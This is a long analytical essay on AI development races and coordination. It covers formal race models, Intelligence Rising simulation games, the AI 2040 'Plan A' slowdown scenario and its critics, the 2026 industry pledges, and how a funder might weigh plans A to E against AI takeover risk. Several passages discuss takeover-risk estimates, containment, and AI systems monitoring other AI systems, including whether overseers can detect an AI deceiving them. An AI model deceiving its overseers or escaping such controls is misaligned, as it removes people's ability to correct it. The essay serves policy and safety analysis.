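*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that temptation formally. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c_i$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c_i - s_i$. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI and avoids disaster with probability $s_i$.

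Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows all the capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below $s-\Delta$, for an expected payoff of about $s-\Delta$. Staying behind gives it $(1-e)s$. It will overtake if

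$$s-\Delta > (1-e)s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that doesn't invite this, which is its lead divided by the enmity ($\Delta/e$), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% if enmity is 1 and 50% if enmity is 0.4.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. If $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If skill counts for twice as much ($\mu=2$), the two-team figure falls to 42%, because leads are larger and cutting safety is less likely to close them.

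A team can choose only its own $s_i$. It can't choose how many rivals it has or the value of $\mu$, which describes the technology. Several teams could lower enmity together by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study one such arrangement, in which developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits. The teams might all agree because each can expect a higher payoff if all of them are safer. With two teams and $e=1$, each team's expected payoff is half of the average safety level, which is one sixth in the race and would be one half if both were fully safe.

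### A race with a shared hazard

In the first model, speed and safety are a single choice. The economist Li Gan separates them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research while its spending on safety stays fixed. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

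Let $V$ be how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative danger. A rule that binds every lab, set to maximise their joint value, accepts the month if $V$ is at least $r$, the monthly cost of receiving money later. A racing lab accepts it only if

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is $Nr$ instead of $r$ because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the value to a lab of taking the prize from the others. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this because some lab always wins the prize.

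With three labs, $r$ at 0.25%, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at one half, a month of delay must remove about 8.3% of cumulative hazard to be worthwhile for a racing lab, but only 0.25% if all three labs delay under a common rule.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on research | Time from automated coding to AI better than the top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
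| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The third and fourth rows correspond roughly to two kinds of policy: making labs liable for the danger they create, and sharing the prize. Either would help a great deal in the model, but no single lab can impose either on the industry.

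Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75% as the upper end of a range that starts at 25%. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set $\kappa$ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, but doesn't independently predict one. The value of delay also depends on safety knowledge growing with calendar time, as in the discussion of EleutherAI's model. If time added no safety knowledge, labs wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule.

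In these calculations, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times what each surviving lab is worth without it, where $N$ is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times that worth, and with five, more than fifteen times. So a company with one serious rival has more reason to try slowing down first than a company with four.

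*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, more bleakly, that players race however large the catastrophe would be. If a player expects its rival to build a dangerous system anyway, and the chance of disaster is the same whether or not the player builds one too, the disaster counts equally against both choices, so making it worse changes nothing. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab's own research adds to the danger, so each has some reason to hold back. Diplomacy with players who think a disaster will happen with or without them requires evidence that the others would stop, and more warnings about the disaster's size won't help.

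### Why information and cheaper safety can raise risk

Armstrong and colleagues call one of their results surprising: the more the teams know about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger. Suppose two teams must choose their safety before learning either capability, with $\mu$ and $e$ both at 1. Each weighs a safer victory against a lower chance of winning, and both settle on

$$s = \frac{\mu}{ne} = 0.5$$

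The chance of disaster is then 50%, compared with an average of 67% when they know everything. Knowledge makes them more careful only if the lead is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise they discover that they are close and cut their precautions.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the same two effects and shows that learning about rivals can lower or raise the risk. It also finds that races are usually at least as dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage as when it does not. Public rankings of AI models could therefore do harm when the leaders are close.

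Secrecy also has a drawback. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Both results can hold, because disclosure is safer when companies have agreed on a minimum level of safety and can't respond to news of a close race by going below it.

Better safety methods can also make racing more attractive. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. But the labs speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Over the range of improvements Gan tried, the extra speed cancelled about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

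Actors' response to a safety improvement can add more risk than the improvement removes. In Grace's two-player game, two players who trust each other can both refrain from building when the chance of disaster is 50%. If a new safety method lowers that chance to 40%, below the 45% threshold, both will build, and the risk rises from zero to 40%. This can happen only if fear was holding the players back. For companies already going as fast as they can, a better method is a clear gain.

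### What simulation games add

Formal models give each player one or two choices, while players in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI development, can negotiate, steal, threaten and lie. There are usually four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can also keep some moves secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

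Good endings almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. This coordination was hard to get and usually came only when governments nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them. Deception was common even when there was an agreement to slow down. Companies told governments how much they cared about safety but often gave it a low priority internally. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events.

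The teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one bloc pulled ahead, the other sometimes used military force to stop it from deploying its system. This made the facilitators more worried about war. They also came to think that agreements need to assure rival governments that they will keep their autonomy.

These observations are useful for finding problems that a plan has overlooked, but they can't show how likely anything is. Three people helped design the games, ran them, and wrote the study from their own recollections and notes. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and these players may expect races and catastrophes more than real leaders do.

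The facilitators also decided during play how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, and they didn't all decide this the same way. The finding that good endings need coordination therefore partly reflects their views about how hard safety is. If alignment is much easier than they think, good endings might need less cooperation.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and also called Plan A, is a detailed scenario in which coordination succeeds. It recommends a course of action and doesn't predict that anyone will follow it. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the text, explains how the deal works:

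- The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make.
- They find the existing chips from sales records and the power use of large data centres.
- They move the chips into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.

The authors estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in data centres large enough to declare. They also report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that it would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new centre. If these figures are right, money isn't the obstacle to verification. But the technology doesn't fully exist yet and would take one or two years to get ready.

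A cheater who hid the remaining 1.5% of a country's computing power still wouldn't win quickly. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, the hidden project would move at about 12% of full speed, so work that would take 18 months with all the chips would take about 12 years. The authors similarly expect a hidden project to need more than a decade. Better algorithms could shorten that considerably.

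Under the deal, existing companies keep developing AI below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use these to work on alignment. At first, safety depends on containment, with guarded data centres, slow connections to the outside, and monitoring by AI systems from other companies and countries. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, they give the systems control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

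The plan doesn't aim for the longest possible delay because the deal is likely to weaken with time. Arms-control treaties have collapsed before, a hidden project would keep advancing, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous system on equipment too small to find.

Companies would also have to publish how they build and train frontier systems. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would let people learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its capability findings at once, no lab can get ahead through its own discoveries, and racing labs slow to the pace of a common rule. He warns that late publication, private research and foreign rivals would weaken this effect. The deal covers foreign rivals only in countries that join it.

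### Objections to the plan

Several critics accept the plan's aim but doubt its methods. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers will discover and publish a method so efficient that a superhuman system can run on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres wouldn't prevent that, so the commenter would restrict the sharing of research and ideally ban most AI research. The AI Futures Project replies that the plan does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the danger.

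Another commenter points out that if secret research gave the US and Chinese governments a very efficient method that nobody else knew, each could run it without the other noticing. The deal would then depend on each government being too afraid of the technology to use it, whereas chip inspections work even if both would like to cheat. This is a good reason to prefer limits on computing power while dangerous AI still needs a lot of it, though neither approach works well once dangerous AI can run on little.

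People who want a longer delay have proposed heavily restricting the chip supply while letting algorithms improve. One supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The authors include their own slower option, Plan S, which they say might even be better than Plan A.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but has no procedures for deciding how to act on what they see. Suppose inspectors find that American systems are becoming deceptive and Chinese ones aren't. The two governments would need to decide whether both must stop and who settles disagreements. Without a rule, each would have an incentive to interpret the evidence in its own favour.

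Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the hardest problem is getting both countries to agree to a deal, before any inspection begins. China might accept the deal because it could catch up, but the United States would probably refuse for the same reason. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to China. Astral Codex Ten agrees that an enforced tie would favour China and sees this as a reason to expect China to accept.

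Friedman's objection is strongest if the United States has a lead it could keep. If the lead is only four to eight months, as the estimates in the previous section suggest, and China might steal some of it, the United States would give up less by signing than it appears to. But many American politicians believe the lead is worth more, and they will decide whether to sign based on that belief. One reader of the plan adds that a government frightened enough to make this deal might take over the AI companies.

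### How one actor can make coordination likelier

A company can't create a treaty, but it can promise to slow down if others do. How well that promise works depends on what the company's rivals want. In Grace's game at 50%, each player prefers to refrain as long as the other does, so a believable conditional promise is enough. In Gan's model, each lab gains by speeding up even if all the others keep to the slower pace, so a promise won't hold without a penalty for breaking it.

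The chance that a conditional promise applies also depends on how many rivals must be careful. In the earlier example with four competitors, Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals had only a 41% chance of applying, because all four had to be careful. If any three were enough, the chance would be 82%, but Anthropic would then have to keep its promise even if the fourth were careless. That is dangerous where the outcome depends on the weakest effort.

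Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, members imposed trade sanctions on those that didn't comply. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. For AI, countries that control the chip supply could start with a small group and sell advanced chips only to those that accept the group's rules.

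Anomaly doubts that treaty design fully explains the different outcomes, because ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels didn't. In AI, the safety tax plays the same role as the price of substitutes. Funders who support research to lower it make an agreement easier to join, but that research might encourage racing if no agreement follows.

Verification research also makes agreements easier to keep. Suppose breaking one would gain a developer $G$, inspectors would catch it with probability $q$, and the penalty is $F$. The developer keeps to the agreement if

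$$qF \ge G$$

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be twice the gain to deter cheating. At 90%, it need only be about 11% larger than the gain. A funder or a single government can pay for better inspection tools now, without knowing whether anyone will sign a treaty. If the tools take two years to develop and nobody starts until governments want a deal, the deal will come two years late or begin without the tools.

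### The pledges of 2026

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate on pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needs pacing and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

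Admitting evaluators is a good example of a move that others copy. A company that does it loses little of its lead, and a rival that refuses looks as if it has something to hide. Evaluators could also help companies keep to an agreed pace, which they can't do unless someone can see how fast each is going. But OpenAI's pledge to admit evaluators did not commit it to slowing down, and a company's promise to do something that barely affects its lead is weak evidence that it would give up much of that lead.

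On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. His model suggests that even if every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times the assumed level, racing would still carry a 54% risk of takeover, compared with about 4% under a common rule. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, but audits don't reduce what a lab gains by reaching superintelligence first.

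No Chinese company signed the accord. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. These could help the two governments compare evidence about how dangerous AI systems are and work out what each would need to inspect, but neither limits anyone's computing power.

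## How the sorting changes what a plan puts first

A funder doesn't build AI or make laws. It can't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre or order OpenAI to slow down, so almost everything it achieves depends on what somebody else does. A funder can therefore easily confuse what it wants to happen with what it can bring about, which makes it a good test of the sorting.

### What a funder can change

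A funder has five main options: safety research, measurement, staff inside AI companies, policy work and verification research. It can decide to fund any of them tomorrow, but each reduces takeover risk only through other people's decisions.

Safety research helps only where developers use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree needs studying, concedes that developing better tools does little by itself to get anyone to adopt them. It raises the concern that some kinds of AI incident will continue even though established practices could prevent them. The admission carries some weight because it comes from researchers, who benefit from larger research budgets. A funder could respond by paying engineers to turn a promising detector into something a company can install in a week.

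Measurement is worth funding only if someone, possibly the funder, would act on the result. If researchers measured how much misbehaviour current audits miss, a figure EleutherAI had to assume, a funder would have a better idea of how much to spend on monitoring.

A funder can also train safety researchers and security specialists, but companies decide whether to hire them and what they may work on. The funder can pay people to draft laws and advise officials, but legislators decide whether to pass those laws. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Kokotajlo wants people to pursue policies including whistleblower protections, chip tracking, and a rule that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research.

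Kokotajlo would like people who understand hardware to work on verification by building auditing tools that protect private data, and kits that let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. The kits and tools would reduce takeover risk only if governments later agreed to use them.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt's October 2025 post introducing Plan C describes five plans, A to E, for dealing with misaligned AI. Each successive plan needs less political will and leaves less time for safety work.

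| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperating closely across borders | About 10 years of slow, controlled development |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

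According to a published abstract of the post, the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. The 7% applies only if Plan A happens, which usually takes several governments, so the low figure alone doesn't show that Plan A deserves most of the effort. Greenblatt also considered how likely each plan is, and concluded that people working on the problem should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. In a Plan E world, where hardly anyone in the companies is trying to reduce the risk, the priority is to build political will.

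If plan $i$ happens with probability $p_i$ and carries a takeover risk of $r_i$, the total risk is

$$\text{risk} = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

A grant can make a better plan likelier or make a given plan less dangerous. For small changes, its effect is approximately

$$\Delta\text{risk} \approx \sum_i r_i\,\Delta p_i + \sum_i p_i\,\Delta r_i$$

The plans' probabilities must add up to 1, so a grant that makes one plan more likely makes another less likely. A careful treaty is worth much more if it replaces a reckless race than if it replaces a slightly less careful treaty.

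### Comparing two grants

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, and a supplement to it contains newer estimates. Hamamoto (2026) reports them second-hand in *What Is AI 2040?*, an article for a Japanese consultancy, and has already had to correct some figures in an earlier version. The plans have also changed since 2025 (Plan B, for example, now means sabotaging Chinese AI projects to gain time), so the new figures shouldn't be used in the same calculation as the 7% and 75%.

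The table's second column gives the range of odds from five of the authors. The third gives illustrative odds chosen within those ranges, because the ranges come from different people and don't form a single forecast. The takeover risks are estimates by Eli Lifland, who wrote the supplement, except for the assumed 50% in the last row.

| Plan in 2026 | Authors' odds | Odds used here | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk |
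|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 10% | 28% | 2.8 points |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | 8–15% | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| C+: slowdown through US regulation | 8–25% | 15% | 55% | 8.3 points |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 10–20% | 15% | 60% | 9 points |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 40% | 75% | 30 points |
| Anything else | | 10% | 50% | 5 points |

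The total is about 60%, and half of it comes from Plan D.

Suppose one grant would raise the probability of Plan A by 1 percentage point at the expense of Plan D. It would lower total risk by

$$0.01 \times (75 - 28) = 0.47 \text{ points}$$

Another grant would make Plan D itself 1 point less dangerous, perhaps by improving the monitoring that companies use while they race. It would lower total risk by

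$$0.40 \times 1 = 0.40 \text{ points}$$

The two are close enough that the funder should choose whichever point costs less. It may also want to check the inputs, because the estimates in *AI 2040* differ by author. Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening and a 45% risk of takeover, while Kokotajlo gives it 30% and 90%. For Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk at about 20% and Kokotajlo at about 70%. For Plan A, the estimates range from 19% to 30%.

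| Fall in total risk from | Odds and risks in the table above | Greenblatt's estimates | Kokotajlo's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving 1 point of probability from D to A | 0.47 points | 0.15–0.26 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Moving 1 point of probability from D to C | 0.15 points | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Making D 1 point less dangerous | 0.40 points | 0.28 | 0.30 |

On Kokotajlo's estimates, replacing the race with an international deal is worth at least twice as much, point for point, as anything else in the table. On Greenblatt's, a company that uses its lead for safety provides most or all of the safety that a treaty would, and making the race safer is worth slightly more. If company-level changes are also easier to bring about, they should come first, as Greenblatt recommended. This reasoning is a reconstruction, since he gave these estimates after the 2025 post and not all the estimates rest on the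 same assumptions.

All of the figures are uncertain. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise values, though confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5–20% for Plan A or something like it, instead of 3–15%. Kokotajlo has explained on a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

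### What a point costs

The equation doesn't show how much money it takes to change any of its terms by a point. Lifland's supplement gives one clue by estimating how much safety work people would do under each plan. The total is about 200 researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A. A funder who adds 20 researchers for a year would therefore increase safety research by 10% under Plan D but by only 0.002% under Plan A.

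Suppose each doubling of safety research makes Plan D 5 points less dangerous. An extra 10% of research then lowers Plan D's risk by about 0.7 points and total risk by about 0.28 points. To lower total risk as much, a policy grant of the same size would have to move about 0.6 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. That is a large shift for a grant that pays 20 salaries, since the authors put the total probability of Plan A at 3–15%.

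The 5 points are invented, and the comparison favors the researchers. They can help only if the company lets them in, shows them its best models and acts on what they find. Some would also take jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled, and if half did, the benefit would fall by about half.

A policy grant might also do more than its target suggests. thezvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Greenblatt as saying that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile, partly because a partial or lower-quality version would still help. Suppose a campaign for Plan A moves 1 point of probability away from Plan D, but three quarters of it ends up at domestic regulation, Plan C+. The campaign still lowers total risk by

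$$0.01 \times (0.25 \times 47 + 0.75 \times 20) = 0.27 \text{ points}$$

or more than half of what complete success would achieve.

Greenblatt's two recommendations are therefore compatible. *AI 2040* is for US policymakers, who could propose a deal to China. His 2025 advice was for people deciding where to put their effort to reduce the risk, and most of them have more influence inside a company than over a president.

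The AI Futures Project has moved towards measures that one government can take. Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 it suggested that it might be good to start with American regulation and expand it into international coordination later. On the estimates above, moving a point from Plan D to Plan C+ is worth 0.20 points, and moving it to Plan A is worth 0.47. Domestic regulation is therefore the better target for a funder if the same money would raise its chances more than about 2.4 times as much as it would raise Plan A's. Counting the possibility that regulation leads to a treaty would lower that threshold.

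These comparisons can't rely on takeover risk alone. Plan B has the second-lowest takeover risk in the table, so a funder that considered only that risk might pay to make sabotage of China more likely. The authors consider even a well-executed Plan B significantly worse than Plan A because of the high risk of war. Lifland gives Plan B and Plan C+ the same 25% chance of leading to a great future.

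### The same intervention for different actors

In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading AI companies spend around half their computing power on AI research, and proposed cutting this to about 10%. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, a company that made this cut would continue at about 45% of its normal pace. The priority this proposal should have in a plan depends on whose plan it is.

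As in the example with three developers, a government could use such a limit to slow the frontier more than the fastest company could alone. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they rely heavily on American progress. A funder has no computing power to limit, but it can pay for a well-drafted rule and people who can explain it. Its expected benefit is the benefit of the limit multiplied by the chance that their work changes what the government does. The limit might therefore come first for a government, well down the list for a company with a close rival, and anywhere in between for a funder, depending on how close the government already is to acting.

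Some advice that is good for one actor is bad for another. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* sets out priorities for Magma, an imaginary developer trying to minimise risks such as takeover. It says that until AI speeds up AI research more than about threefold, Magma should improve its capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation. This mainly means raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building extreme security.

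Magma would control how it used the lead it gained from moving fast. A funder that followed the same advice by investing in a real developer would help create a lead it didn't control, and the developer's managers might use that lead to win customers. The advice about preparation applies much better to a funder, which can pay for public demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or train security specialists without making anyone's models more capable.

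Rankings also change when an analyst reclassifies a quantity. Suppose a funder can spend a certain sum on monitoring that makes Plan D half a point less dangerous, for a reduction of 0.2 points in total risk. For the same money, it could develop inspection tools for a treaty. These do nothing unless the American and Chinese governments come to want a deal, which happens with probability $w$. If they do, having the tools ready raises the chance of Plan A by 10 points at the expense of Plan D, so the reduction in total risk is

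$$w \times 0.10 \times 47 = 4.7w \text{ points}$$

An analyst who treats the two governments' unwillingness as fixed sets $w$ to zero and drops the inspection tools. If the analyst allows that it might change, the tools rank above monitoring when $w$ is more than about 4%. These numbers are illustrative too, but even the authors' lowest odds for Plan A are 3%, and $w$ should be higher than that because governments that want a deal may still fail to reach one.

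For an AI company, the ranking might be reversed. It can install better monitoring this month and get the whole benefit on its own systems, but it would share the benefit of inspection tools with everyone else.

### Playbooks and breadth-first plans

A funder can also choose measures that help in many possible futures instead of betting on one. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, from 2023, Karnofsky distinguishes a plan from a playbook. Someone starting a company needs a plan, because doing nothing guarantees there will be no company. He thinks AI risk is different, because there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the field of AI safety never grows and never makes a surprising discovery. He therefore prefers a playbook, a collection of measures that each help a little if they go fairly well, help a lot if they go very well, and don't depend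 on the others succeeding.

His four are alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security, which fits the description best. He thinks a handful of excellent specialists could make it difficult and unreliable for a state to steal a powerful model, and that even slowing the theft so that it takes months could make a huge difference. A funder that trained those specialists would need only one company to hire them.

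Standards have had mixed results since he wrote. He hoped that a few companies would adopt a voluntary standard, that holding out would start to look odd, and that governments would later copy the standard into law. Much of this has happened, as the spread of policies like Anthropic's shows. But he also imagined a standard that would bar a company from deploying a dangerous model, or scaling up much further, without strong evidence that the model was secure and aligned. In 2026 he led the revision that removed Anthropic's promise to stop if it lacked such evidence. His reason was close to a concern he had listed in 2023, that careless companies might overtake careful ones. This mixed record is some evidence for choosing measures that are useful even when they only partly work.

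He calls support for AI companies the trickiest item on the list, with the greatest potential for harm. It depends on whether the company's leaders are trustworthy, and he knows of no failsafe way to find out. (He discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns shares in it and in OpenAI.) A funder also has to consider how rivals respond, since even a careful company adds competition when it is well funded. He replies that a company can keep its effect on the race fairly small by never releasing anything more advanced than others already have. This would not limit the systems the company uses internally, where much of the danger in EleutherAI's model arises.

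Karnofsky suggests that most people choose among the measures according to what they are good at. A funder can hire people with any of the skills, so it has to choose by estimating what each measure would add.

The argument for "breadth-first" plans starts from a different worry, that many plans for safe AI work only if every one of a series of conditions holds. With eight independent conditions that are each 90% likely to hold, such a plan has only a 43% chance of working. A breadth-first plan instead combines measures that depend on different conditions. If there are three measures, each with an independent 50% chance of being enough to prevent a takeover, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%.

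Most of that gain disappears if the measures share a weakness. Suppose there is a 60% chance that overseers can tell when an AI system is deceiving them, and all three measures fail if they can't. If they can, each measure independently has a five-in-six chance of working. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 60%. A funder that pays for three kinds of monitoring may therefore have less protection than it thinks. Combining monitoring with chip inspections and defences against theft would be broader, because the last two don't depend on detecting deception.

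The benefits of Karnofsky's four measures add up, so a funder could reasonably divide its money among them. Breadth-first plans rely on at least one measure being sufficient, so a funder that spreads its money too thinly could end up with none that is. For example, an inspection system that covers half of a country's chips is much less than half as useful as one that covers them all, because a cheater can use the uninspected half.

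People who expect a takeover by default often find a playbook too modest. Karnofsky acknowledges this and says he mostly doesn't understand where their confidence comes from. A high starting risk alone is no reason to reject small improvements, since a fall from 90% to 89% prevents as many takeovers, on average, as a fall from 45% to 44%. The pessimists have a stronger case if they think the small measures would all fail for the same reason, for instance because AI systems soon become too capable for people to monitor or contain. In that case, only a plan that delays those systems would help, and the funder should pay for it even if it is unlikely to work.

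### If everyone treats coordination as out of reach

Sorting quantities by which actor can change them could make coordination less likely. If every company, government and funder concludes that it can't secure an international deal alone, none of them will work on one, and the deal won't happen.

Funders can lower the risk less than they could have together, even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose an inspection system costs $50 million, does nothing until it is complete, and would then lower total takeover risk by 1 point. Five funders have $10 million each. Each could instead spend its money on monitoring, which would certainly lower the risk by 0.1 points. A funder should pay for the inspection system only if the chance that all four others also pay is above 10%. If it thinks each of the others is independently 50% likely to pay, that chance is about 6%, so it chooses monitoring.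 The others reason the same way, and together they lower the risk by 0.5 points instead of 1. If each had thought the others were 60% likely to pay, the chance would have been about 13%, and all five would have paid for the inspection system.

The funders can solve this by treating the group as an actor. One of them can ask the rest to sign a pledge under which each pays for the inspection system only if all the others do, and otherwise spends its money on monitoring, so nobody loses by signing. A funder should therefore count bringing other funders together among the things it can do, especially since this may cost almost nothing compared with the project.

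Conditional pledges are harder for governments than for funders, because a government can't recover a lost lead as easily as a funder can redirect $10 million. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed that people who disagree about AI agree now on events that would show the danger is real, such as unemployment above 25%. They would then become more open to a slowdown if enough of these events occurred. thezvi likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already rushed past many supposed red lines. A funder could still pay someone to draft such a list, which would at least make it more embarrassing for officials to change their standards afterwards.

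thezvi answers the claim that America or China would never accept Plan A with "Not with that attitude". He points to the pandemic, when governments adopted lockdowns and cash payments that would have seemed impossible a few months earlier, and argues that better planning in January 2020 would have been extremely valuable. The comparison supports preparing for a deal before anyone wants one. It doesn't show how likely a deal is, because people remember the impossible policies that happened and forget the ones that never did.

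The strongest reply is that a funder can think coordination will probably fail and still fund it, if success would matter enough and the money would make a difference. In the comparison with monitoring, the inspection tools came out ahead at a 4% chance that governments would want a deal. This result also depends on how much the tools would help, which is easy to overlook. If ready-made tools raised the chance of a deal by 1 percentage point instead of 10, the chance that governments want one would have to be above 43% for the tools to come out ahead.

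A deal that fails could also leave the world worse off. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses "dry tinder" to mean the computing power and software that would build up in many countries while a deal held. If the deal then collapsed, the race would be much faster than if nobody had paused, and a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes that each side build its new data centres where the other could destroy them.

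The risk that a deal collapses matters less if the race would have been very dangerous anyway. Suppose a collapse leads to a takeover 85% of the time, and Lifland's 28% for Plan A covers only a deal that holds. Trying for a deal is then safer than Plan D, at 75%, unless the chance of collapse is above 82%. For someone who puts the risk of takeover at 45% in a race and 25% under a lasting deal, the limit is 33%. Forethought also notes that the problem is a minor drawback for people who are very pessimistic about the default path.

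To make these comparisons properly, a funder would need evidence about tractability, meaning how much a given amount of effort would change each quantity. Expert surveys don't yet provide it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of how likely each of 24 AI risks was to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, under business as usual and with pragmatic measures to reduce the risks. With those measures, the estimate fell by 8 percentage points to 9% for misalignment and by 10 points to 7% for competitive dynamics, which include racing.

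The estimated risk from competition between developers therefore fell by well over half, and the risk from misalignment by a little under half. The study's design can't separate how tractable the experts thought a risk was from how severe it was to begin with, so the larger drop doesn't show that racing is easier to fix. The experts may also have had in mind measures already under way, which an extra grant would not affect. The figures combine the efforts of everyone who might act, as Carlsmith's 65% for claim 4 did.

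A more useful survey would ask how much $10 million from a funder would change the odds of a particular law, or how many companies would install a particular detector if it were free. Funders could also count how many of the methods they paid for are in use at leading companies, how many of the people they trained got jobs that affect safety decisions, and how often officials used the policy drafts they funded. They would still have to estimate what would have happened without the money. There are few treaty cases to count, so a funder might learn more by asking the officials who negotiated earlier inspection agreements whether they had to wait for the technology.
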